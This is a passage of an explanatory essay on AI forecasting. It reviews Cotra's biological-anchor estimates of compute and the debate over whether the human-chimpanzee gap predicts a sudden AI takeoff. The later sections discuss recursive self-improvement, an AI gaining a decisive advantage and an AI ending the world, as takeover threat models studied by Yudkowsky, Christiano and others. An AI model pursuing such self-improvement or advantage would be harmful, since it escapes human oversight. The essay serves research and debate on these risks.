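As a rough calculation from these inputs, suppose that a chip bought for $10,000 in 2020 runs for three years at a third of its top speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ignoring electricity, a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. After a millionfold fall in price, it buys 3 × 10²³. By 2100, 1% of US output is about $2 trillion, which buys 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP at that price. So the evolution anchor is still slightly too expensive in 2100, even after prices and algorithms have improved as far as Cotra allowed. On the same assumptions, developers can afford the adjusted lifetime anchor in about 2026.

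Combining all the anchors by weight gave Cotra a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her bottom line at the time was about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Shifting weight from the evolution anchor to the smaller anchors makes the forecast earlier.

### The cost of a world

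Neurons respond to their environment, so rerunning evolution also requires simulating an environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that Cotra's figure leaves out this computation. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated it for two of Sempere's examples. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine capable of about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Running these machines for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP respectively, which is negligible compared with Cotra's 10⁴¹.

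But a single game of Minecraft is too small an environment for 10²¹ worms. Giving the environment as much computation as the animals, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, the environment's share would be about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every square ten metres on a side, or four times the Minecraft hardware. This might be enough to simulate a fairly convincing landscape for large animals. If every worm needed its own game of Minecraft, however, the environment would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the neurons would add very little to the total.

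The highest estimate comes from meanderingmoose, who argued that a true upper bound must include molecules, since evolution changes DNA. The calculation takes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other organisms and their surroundings, and allows one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is almost certainly too low, because atoms interact, and they call the factor of a million arbitrary.

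Evolving intelligence seems unlikely to require simulating every atom in every ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom expected the best environment for evolving intelligence to look unlike nature, with tasks that reward abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, thought simulating the environment could take a significant fraction of the computation needed to rerun evolution, but did not expect this to delay transformative AI. Lin was more concerned that evolution searched a much larger space of brain designs than the neural networks of 2020 cover, and nobody knows how to measure that space.

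Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation the simplest adequate environment would take, but gave up after about 20 hours. They found that they had gone from measuring what evolution needed to guessing what might have been enough. The same difficulty affects every attempt to shrink or simplify the simulation. Evolution took place in the real world, so its environment didn't have to be simulated, and history doesn't show how much of that environment was necessary.

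### Energy as a limit

The forecaster Ege Erdil bounded evolution's computation using the energy in sunlight rather than a count of animals. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy, proportional to temperature, for erasing one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, it is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth's energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year would therefore allow at most about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.

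Erdil then reduced this figure by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude in four steps. Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real physical systems use perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy, and evolution used only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy available. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3, which lowers the figure by another factor of 100. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

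Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy efficiency of human computation in place of Landauer's minimum. They reasoned that a human brain or body gets more computation from a joule than the Earth does on average, since most sunlight powers no information processing. They report an upper bound of about 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy consumption, and about 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the calories that feed the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are much lower, roughly 10³⁷ to 10³⁸.

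The upper bounds do not follow from the method as described. Erdil's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10³³ joules. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, and at that efficiency the whole budget would support 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Getting 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP requires counting only about one joule in three million. That may be a fair guess at the share that reached nerve cells, because plants capture only about a thousandth of the energy in sunlight and most of what animals eat goes to other tissues. But the estimate then depends on that share, which is not well known, so it loses the advantage of starting from the well-known total for sunlight.

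An energy limit also applies only to evolution as it happened in nature. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a computer might need more than the Earth's energy budget to simulate evolution.

### Luck and waste

Earth may have been unusually lucky, and the observation selection effect would keep us from noticing. If so, most reruns of the same length might fail. Erdil estimated how much more computation this could require. In the median scenario of economist Robin Hanson's model of how often space-expanding civilisations arise, one appears for every 10²⁰ planets. Taken at face value, this could mean running evolution 10²⁰ times. But the AI researcher John Schulman noted that many short searches in parallel achieve much less than one search that runs longer by the same factor. A programmer could therefore avoid most of the extra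 runs by making each run modestly longer. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

The correction might also be zero. In Hanson's model, the very improbable steps in evolution are spaced roughly evenly through the history of life, so the last one would have happened about 300 million years ago. Erdil argued that all the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years. If both are right, luck played little role in the part of evolution that AI developers have to match.

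Natural selection's inefficiency works in the opposite direction and could matter far more. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of evolution went toward things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Where animals died young, they had little time to benefit from learning, so selection for it was weak. A programmer could avoid all this and test a brain design without simulating the animal's whole life.

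Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the saving in computation would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10⁴¹ FLOP, those savings would leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ and 10¹⁶ FLOP respectively. A human brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in ten seconds, so a saving of 25 orders of magnitude is believable only if the starting estimate assigns much more computation to each neuron. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

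Without large savings in computation, nobody could come close to rerunning evolution. A good AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10¹² FLOP per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, or about 190 million years of the world's energy use in 2010. In *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield separately considered a much smaller search, with several co-evolving species and repeated attempts. He estimated that it would take about 200 years of the world's energy use, under assumptions he called very optimistic.

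### Does biology constrain the date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, he held that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, and that the algorithms behind transformative AI will look nothing like those of 2020. If so, the amount of computation that brains or evolution used can't tell us how much the new algorithms will need. Someone in the 1960s could not have worked out how much computation a modern language model needs by asking how much ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple scripts, would need to match one. Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring AI much sooner than Cotra did.

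Reviewing the dispute, Astral Codex Ten compared the method to a Victorian scientist's forecasting space travel by extrapolating the size of ships until they are as big as the Moon. Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware, because researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have enough computing power to run them. If so, the growth of computing power would roughly determine when new kinds of algorithm arrive.

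Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful because it can limit the range of plausible dates without identifying a specific one. The possibility of an algorithm that needs less computation doesn't undermine an upper bound, since such an algorithm would make AI arrive earlier than the bound.

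Yudkowsky's criticism counts against using the anchors to estimate a most likely date, as Cotra's weighted average did. The bound depends on a weaker claim, which Cotra also made. She stated that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying if they had 2020 algorithms, all the data they wanted and an amount of computation somewhere between a lifetime's and evolution's. Anyone who thinks those algorithms lack something essential that no amount of computation would supply has no reason to accept the bound. Cotra herself assigned a 10% chance to every anchor being too low.

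### How the forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander judges that Cotra was right about most of the difficult questions but wrong about the date. AI improved mainly because developers used more computation, and the improvement was fairly predictable. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of algorithm to overturn the trend, but none has yet. However, Alexander no longer found a median around 2050 plausible, and he put the range of current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

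Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year, a gap that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. Spending and hardware prices were close to the forecast, but algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected them to improve by about 30%.

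To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not work directly on a task that nobody had yet achieved. She said she had studied this part of the model least. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

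The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the anchor based on a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

The largest training run that Epoch AI know of, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of Epoch AI's estimates are rough, because they sometimes infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when its developer publishes too little to calculate it directly. An unofficial forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and forecasts about 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028.

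Cotra's anchors are based on the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table compares this figure and the unadjusted one with each anchor.

| Anchor (FLOP) | Grok 4's actual training compute | In 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, unadjusted (10²⁴) | 500 times above | 120,000 times above |
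| Lifetime, adjusted (10²⁸) | 20 times below | 12 times above |
| Neural network, short feedback (10³²) | 200,000 times below | 800 times below |
| Genome (10³³) | 2 million times below | 8,000 times below |
| Neural network, medium feedback (3 × 10³⁴) | 60 million times below | 250,000 times below |
| Neural network, long feedback (10³⁷) | 20 billion times below | 80 million times below |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | 200 trillion times below | 800 billion times below |

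The nematodes in Cotra's estimate would have performed as much computation in 50 seconds as Grok 4's training used. Models trained with about this much computation can already do many software tasks that take people hours, and Lifland and colleagues think AI may automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, the evolution anchor will have been a correct upper bound, but many billions of times higher than the computation needed, even after allowing for better algorithms.

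The bound is very hard to refute. Only a failure with 10⁴¹ FLOP would show that it was too low, and no developer will be able to afford such a run for a very long time. The disputes about environments, sunlight and luck matter little to most forecasts, since adding six orders of magnitude to the anchor changes almost nothing for someone who expects AI to need 10³⁰ FLOP. But the addition matters a great deal to someone who doubts that AI can be built with less computation than evolution used, because 10⁴⁷ FLOP is far beyond what Cotra's assumptions make affordable this century.

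## The case that the gap between apes and humans predicts a sudden takeoff

Since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, brains in the human lineage have grown three- or fourfold while keeping the same general layout. Humans have gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees still live much as they did before. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that AI may make a similar leap. If modest changes to a brain had such large effects, modest changes to an AI could too, and an AI may be able to make those changes to itself.

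### "Surprised by Brains"

Yudkowsky made the argument in an online debate with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to speed up the whole economy rather than put one project far ahead of the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.

The post "Surprised by Brains" describes two observers who have watched the universe up to the first hominins with language, but have never seen intelligence before. The Believer predicts that brains will one day take only centuries to design complex machines, which take natural selection hundreds of thousands of years. The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing any such machines. The Believer's boldest prediction is that a billion years from now, brains will be able to design a machine with a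 thousand parts in ten years. Engineers already do better than that, so even the Believer badly underestimated the leap.

The story shows that a long record of slow progress can mislead sensible people, but not how often to expect a leap. An observer who had predicted a leap when animals first evolved eyes, and again when they evolved backbones, would have been wrong both times.

The Skeptic also asks why chimpanzees would not keep up, since they share about 95% of their genes with hominins and so should be about 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer guesses that learning may compound during childhood, or that thinking may have a critical threshold, so that lacking one component makes a large difference. In the next day's post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested a chain of improvements in which understanding others helped hominins to understand themselves, which made language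 possible, and language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He conceded that this was a sample of one, produced by a process very unlike human thought. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the following week, he wrote that the gap only "lightly suggests" a threshold and might not apply to AI at all.

Hanson had a different explanation for why chimpanzees fell so far behind. Genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so an improvement in hominin brains could spread only if hominins did. People copy one another's inventions, which has kept any one group's lead much smaller. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a forum post, makes the same objection. Yudkowsky replied that people could not install an AI's better algorithms in their heads. Hanson then asked why other AIs could not copy them. Yudkowsky later agreed that hominins would not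 have pulled far ahead if their improvements had spread to other primates. Hanson's objection therefore weakens the case that one AI project will leave the rest behind, but all the projects together could still advance very fast.

### Why the brain kept growing

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out what the fossil record implies about returns on intelligence. He used "returns" to mean how much an additional investment, such as more neurons or more natural selection, improves thinking.

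His derivation starts from the body's energy budget. Energy an animal uses for its brain can't go to its immune system or muscles. If a little more energy would increase reproduction more when used by the immune system than by the brain, natural selection will favour animals that shift energy from the brain to the immune system. Each further shift helps less, so in a species near equilibrium, the last unit of energy should add about the same fitness wherever the body uses it.

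Suppose a mutation gives humans a more efficient way of thinking, so the brain can do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. Natural selection could then favour a smaller brain that thinks as well as before, or a brain of the same size or larger that thinks better. Yudkowsky compares this to lighting. If your rooms are already as bright as you want, more efficient bulbs will reduce your electricity bill. If you wanted more light but could not afford it, you may buy so many of the new bulbs that the bill rises. Economists call the second result the Jevons paradox.

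Hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable. He also concluded that more neurons kept improving thinking, and better thinking kept improving reproduction, without sharply diminishing returns.

In a simple model, the brain's total cognitive work is its number of neurons multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and each neuron reduces fitness by a fixed amount. More efficient algorithms then increase the best brain size only if each doubling of cognitive work adds more fitness than the last. If every doubling adds the same amount, the best size doesn't change, and if each adds less than the one before, it shrinks.

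The derivation assumes that neurons did not become easier to feed. If food became easier to get, for example because hominins ate more meat and learned to cook, their brains could have grown even with sharply falling returns and no better algorithms. Yudkowsky himself concluded only that the record refuted the claim that each equal step in intelligence requires many times more hardware than the last, since five million years of improvement had not needed even a hundredfold increase in brain size. He said it revealed very little about the returns on a larger brain with the same algorithms.

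He also saw signs that human brains had stopped getting larger. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and some people today have unusually large heads even though their births didn't endanger their mothers. So there has probably been no strong recent selection for larger brains.

### Fitness and intelligence

How much a larger brain improves thinking can differ greatly from how much better thinking increases reproduction. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, whom many considered the cleverest person of the 20th century, had only one child.

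Yudkowsky's case that returns did not fall over time also has to account for this difference. He counted 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer, unless it contained far less improvement. Yudkowsky acknowledged that someone could object to his choice of species, but thought that brain sizes, tools and campfires also showed steady or slightly accelerating progress.

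However, natural selection may have acted more strongly on brains over time, since the more hominins did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. Progress could then look steady even while each unit of selection achieved less. Yudkowsky answered with two formulas from population genetics. A mutation that increases its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. In a population of *N*, that spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

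| Advantage of the mutation | Chance that it spreads to everyone | Time needed in a population of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 generations, or about 22,000 years |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 generations, or about 2.2 million years |

If the advantage of each new mutation had fallen a hundredfold, hominin brains would have almost stopped evolving. But the formula measures advantage by number of offspring, so it does not show that the improvements in thinking stayed large. If people prefer to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny difference in intelligence can have a large effect on reproduction. A peacock's tail can grow for the same reason without becoming any more useful. Yudkowsky agreed that, to the extent such sexual selection took place, the record is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI working on a scientific problem gets no extra benefit from being slightly better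 than its rivals. Competition for status or food could also make small differences in intelligence matter more for reproduction.

He also argued that, if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has far better poison than all the rest. But other hominins did come close to modern humans. All of them are now extinct, so the gap between humans and their nearest living relatives is partly a result of which species survived.

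### Stall or accelerate

Even if the record shows steady returns, a takeoff forecast also has to account for self-improvement. Natural selection improved hominin brains, but smarter hominins did not make mutations any better. An AI that can do AI research would contribute to its own improvement. Yudkowsky claimed that such an AI should either stall, because it cannot yet make significant improvements, or accelerate, because each improvement helps it find the next.

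Suppose that intelligence is proportional to the total effort put into improving it. If the effort comes from outside at a steady rate, intelligence grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the mind supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and intelligence grows exponentially, *y* = e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky compared the exponential case to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of collecting the same payment every year.

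The calculation gives a reason to expect acceleration, but not a sudden takeoff. An AI that improved itself by only 3% a year would leave plenty of time to react, and the fossil record does not show how large *m* would be for a machine. The result also depends on how intelligence grows with total effort. If it grows only with the square root of effort, a mind that improves itself will progress at a constant rate. Yudkowsky therefore needs the evidence from brain growth to rule out returns that diminish this quickly, but that evidence is mostly about fitness.

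A mind that improves itself stalls when it runs out of improvements to make. A compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run, can make itself faster once but then gains nothing more. Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules, improved for a while and then stopped. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more of the same size, one improvement grows into a total of two when *k* is 0.5, ten when *k* is 0.9, and a hundred when *k* is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the process continues until something outside it limits it.

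Yudkowsky sketched three possible futures, depending on *k*. If *k* is below 1, AI research yields less and less, and life goes on much as before. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, which is roughly what he took Hanson to expect. If *k* is far above 1 and each round of improvement is quick, a sudden takeoff follows. He thought a gradual path required returns to fall at exactly the right rate, and called this unlikely. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* replied that Yudkowsky had no basis for calling any particular path unlikely, since he had also said nobody could predict the path mathematically. AI Impacts raise the related difficulty that feedback loops are common, but very few become fast and powerful enough to dominate the world.

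### The threshold and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky took the number *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite and slowly withdrew a rod that absorbed neutrons. At first, the radiation rose and then levelled off each time they moved the rod. Then they withdrew it another twelve inches, a movement much like the earlier ones, and *k* reached 1.0006. This time the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down.

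How fast the reaction grew depended on when the neutrons came out as well as on *k*. About 0.6% of them came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, an improvement that requires a new chip factory might correspond to a delayed neutron, and a change to software might correspond to an immediate one. Yudkowsky said he meant the pile as an illustration of his idea, not as an argument by analogy.

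He returned to it in 2025 with Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that smooth progress can have abrupt effects when it crosses a threshold. METR had found that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing fairly smoothly, but the radiation in Fermi's pile also rose smoothly. They take the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has at least one such threshold, because hominin brains improved in small steps and a huge difference in achievement followed.

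This version does not require discontinuous progress in the AI systems themselves. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues that Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments can also support a fast but continuous takeoff.

The comparison's weakness is that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when his pile would become self-sustaining, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what the human threshold was or how far AI is from a similar one. Their candidates for the human threshold include communication, abstract concepts and a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They add that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. A lack of sudden change in AI can't refute a threshold at an unknown point, because AI may not have reached it yet. Yudkowsky and Soares do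 not rest their book's main claim on takeoff speed, and they use the possibility of thresholds mainly as a reason to act early.

### Better algorithms or bigger brains

Yudkowsky's account of the human-chimpanzee gap changed in emphasis between 2013 and 2025. In 2013 he wrote that most of the differences were almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. He reasoned that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so humans would have evolved much sooner if an *Australopithecus* brain had only needed to grow fourfold. In 2025 he and Soares wrote that the main visible difference in anatomy is size, and described the human brain as a larger, slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's. The two accounts lead to different expectations for AI, but they are compatible. In 2013 he also said that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, and in 2025 he and Soares allowed for some differences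 in wiring.

If algorithms made the difference between apes and humans, a leap in AI should follow the discovery of a better method, and trends in computing power would give little warning of it. A project that kept the method secret might get far ahead. Robin Hanson doubted that single discoveries matter so much. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him as saying that in 60 years of AI research, the overall design of a system had made only a modest difference to its performance. Hanson told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain. He said his view would be influenced by evidence that the design of human brains differs in important ways from that of other primate brains.

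If size made the difference, making an AI a few times larger might be enough to produce a similar leap, and this is easier to check. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and that GPT-4, released four years later, has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is roughly five fourfold increases. The models improved enormously, but none of the five steps had effects comparable to the difference between chimpanzees and people. So size alone does not produce such a leap every time, although it might at one particular point.

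AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt even that. If adding hardware were a cheap way to make AI much more capable, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they approached human level, so they would have little more to add suddenly. Rapid growth in spending on training compute fits this argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not choose between the two accounts. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, also from the supplement, they say that AI may need only a little more scale, or one new algorithm, or four. Their uncertainty is fair, since nobody knows the answer, but it means the human-chimpanzee gap is little help in deciding which AI trends to watch.

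### A different curve for engineers

Like Shulman, Yudkowsky expected engineers to find each step towards intelligence easier than natural selection did, because they can plan. Animals almost never evolved freely rotating wheels, for example, because half a wheel is useless. But he recognised that this advantage does not determine how long the later steps would take relative to the earlier ones. Engineers might take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, if the early steps were vastly easier for them than for evolution and the last ones only slightly easier.

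He said this would astonish him. Natural selection needed hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to produce modern humans. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain structure, so he compared human intelligence to the icing on a cake, which should be no harder to make than the cake itself.

This reasoning applies to engineers who build something like an animal brain and then improve it. Yudkowsky recognised the exception in a footnote. If the second stage took as long as the first, he would suppose that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, just as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. Language models are an exception of this kind. They learned from text that people wrote, and could write essays and code before they could reliably do many things that a young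 ape can. If AI does not gain abilities in the order that evolution produced them, the short final stage of human evolution gives little reason to expect a short final stage in AI.

### Gains that happen only once

Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from changes that can happen only once. Humans are far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. Yudkowsky accepted that any part of human success due to population size or writing could not also be credited to better brains. If most of the gap came from becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all, an AI with a better brain than ours would not get the same benefit again.

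He answered that people may have only just crossed this threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might copy complete skills from one to another. He then raised the objection that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. He countered that the printing press came long after speech and writing and seemed to bring even larger gains. He was willing to believe that hominins had crossed important thresholds, but very doubtful that none remained. He also admitted that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about gains of this kind.

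Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), criticised the common claim that AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. He argued that humans were the first to acquire symbolic language and to build on earlier technology, and that later minds can only improve on these abilities. For instance, physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could only refine those predictions. People also understand enough physics, economics and game theory to say something about any future intelligence, while chimpanzees understand almost nothing about human politics. Vinding thought most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees had developed through culture, long after the first humans, so changes inside a single machine would not have comparable effects by themselves.

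His argument is convincing against the idea that a superintelligent AI must be completely incomprehensible, but it is weaker evidence that such an AI's achievements would be limited. A person may understand the rules of chess perfectly and still lose every game to a computer. An AI could also gain a large advantage from many improvements that are each only a matter of degree.

Vinding also questioned the idea that all humans sit close together on a scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees just below and AI soon far above. On the usual chess rating scale, a beginner scores about 300 and the best human rating ever is 2,882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3,600, so the best player is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, by which time they had about a million times more computing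 power.

Nobody can improve on perfect play in chess, and many problems have no such limit, so the short distance above the best human may not be typical. The four decades are better evidence against a sudden takeoff, because they show that the range of human ability can be wide enough for machines to cross slowly. But people made all the improvements to those chess programs, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when programs begin to improve themselves.

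## The case that the gap reflects what natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano responded to the argument from apes and humans in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He accepted that humans had quickly left chimpanzees far behind, but he thought this happened because natural selection began to reward different abilities. Natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees for building rockets, whereas people spent decades trying to make chess programs win. He expected no such change in AI research, so he saw little reason to expect a similar leap there.

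### What helps a chimpanzee

In the central passage of the essay, Christiano argues that the problems a chimpanzee faces have little to do with the abilities that made humans so successful. A chimpanzee that finds more fruit may raise more young, but one that is slightly better at inventing things may not. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology or science could therefore have failed to spread. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes the passage in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

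Natural selection would miss such changes partly because it lacks foresight. Christiano adds that intelligence is extremely good for groups of humans, but selection acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing on what they know.

A made-up example shows how this could look like a leap. Suppose reasoning ability grows by one unit every million years as a by-product of selection for other things. After 100 million years, conditions change so that better reasoning itself improves reproduction, and reasoning ability starts to grow by 50 units every million years. Two million years later, it has doubled, so half of the growth has come in the last 2% of the time. A graph of the whole period bends sharply, but no single change to the brain had an unusually large effect.

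Christiano claims that a search makes steady progress on whatever it selects for, but can produce very rapid changes in anything else. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so he expects usefulness to improve steadily. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage would be nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would have been trying to make it useful all along. Christiano thought that such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over the rest of the world in 2018.

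He therefore predicted that weaker general systems would transform the world well before the most powerful ones existed. He argued that for most technologies, a slightly worse version is easier to build and has almost as large an effect. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

If Christiano is right about natural selection, the human-chimpanzee gap is not good evidence that AI will leap ahead, and it is not evidence of smooth progress either. He bases his case for smooth progress on how people have developed other technologies.

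### A small change that opened many domains

Yudkowsky replied to the essay section by section and then debated it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agreed that natural selection had not favoured human ancestors for doing science, but he thought the outcome was still important evidence. Selection had favoured brains that were good at things like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and those same brains could also design nuclear power stations. Designing one takes chemistry, metallurgy and other subjects that no early hominin practised, so selection cannot have produced each skill separately.

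Yudkowsky thought natural selection could not have added very many genes since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, so he concluded that some small addition to an ape's brain makes it capable in many domains at once. If so, designs with this property exist regardless of what selection was favouring at the time, and AI researchers may find one.

He also denied that a technology's immediate predecessor usually has nearly as much effect as the technology itself. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. Similarly, no one released a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

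Yudkowsky conceded that generality should develop somewhat differently when developers aim for it. He described the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero as broad but shallow, because they had learned simple patterns from enormous amounts of data. This gave AI another way to gain ability in some domains, but he thought researchers might still find deeper generality before shallow systems had transformed the economy. He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without working out how ability grows with investment, which Yudkowsky had tried to do for brains in 2013.

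His argument is convincing evidence that very general designs exist, but weaker evidence that they are only a small step from nearly useless systems. Chimpanzees may be bad at science partly because selection never favoured the ones that were better at it. They therefore cannot show how useful a brain with 95% of the human machinery would be if someone had developed it for science. Nobody knows how many of the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees mattered.

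Christiano expected AI systems to speed up AI research gradually. At some point they might double its speed, then double it again six months later, and again after another three months. If one system could improve itself enormously in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done the same in a month, so the takeoff would have started with the earlier system. Yudkowsky expected laws and bureaucracy to keep many weaker systems from having much economic effect. For example, a company might develop a true self-driving car and then build an AI that ends the world before regulators approve the car.

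Some of what has happened since fits Christiano's view. He predicted that poor coding assistants would gradually become good enough to speed up programming a great deal, and AI models can now do many software tasks that take people hours. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. But Yudkowsky also said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became very important within ten years without reaching what he called the core of generality. Useful language models therefore favour Christiano's view only slightly, since both views allowed for them.

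### Ngo's two questions

Ngo split the dispute into two questions: whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He asked about culture because nearly all intellectual work builds on other people's knowledge, and a primitive form of culture is easier to imagine than a primitive form of science.

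He gave a 50% chance that the answer to the first question is yes, and 30% for the second. As Ngo frames it, Christiano's argument depends on both answers being yes, which has a probability of 15% if the two are independent. One commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that the debate had gone through several layers of argument and counterargument. At each layer he became less sure that they were arguing about the right thing, so a conclusion several layers down should not change the overall forecast much.

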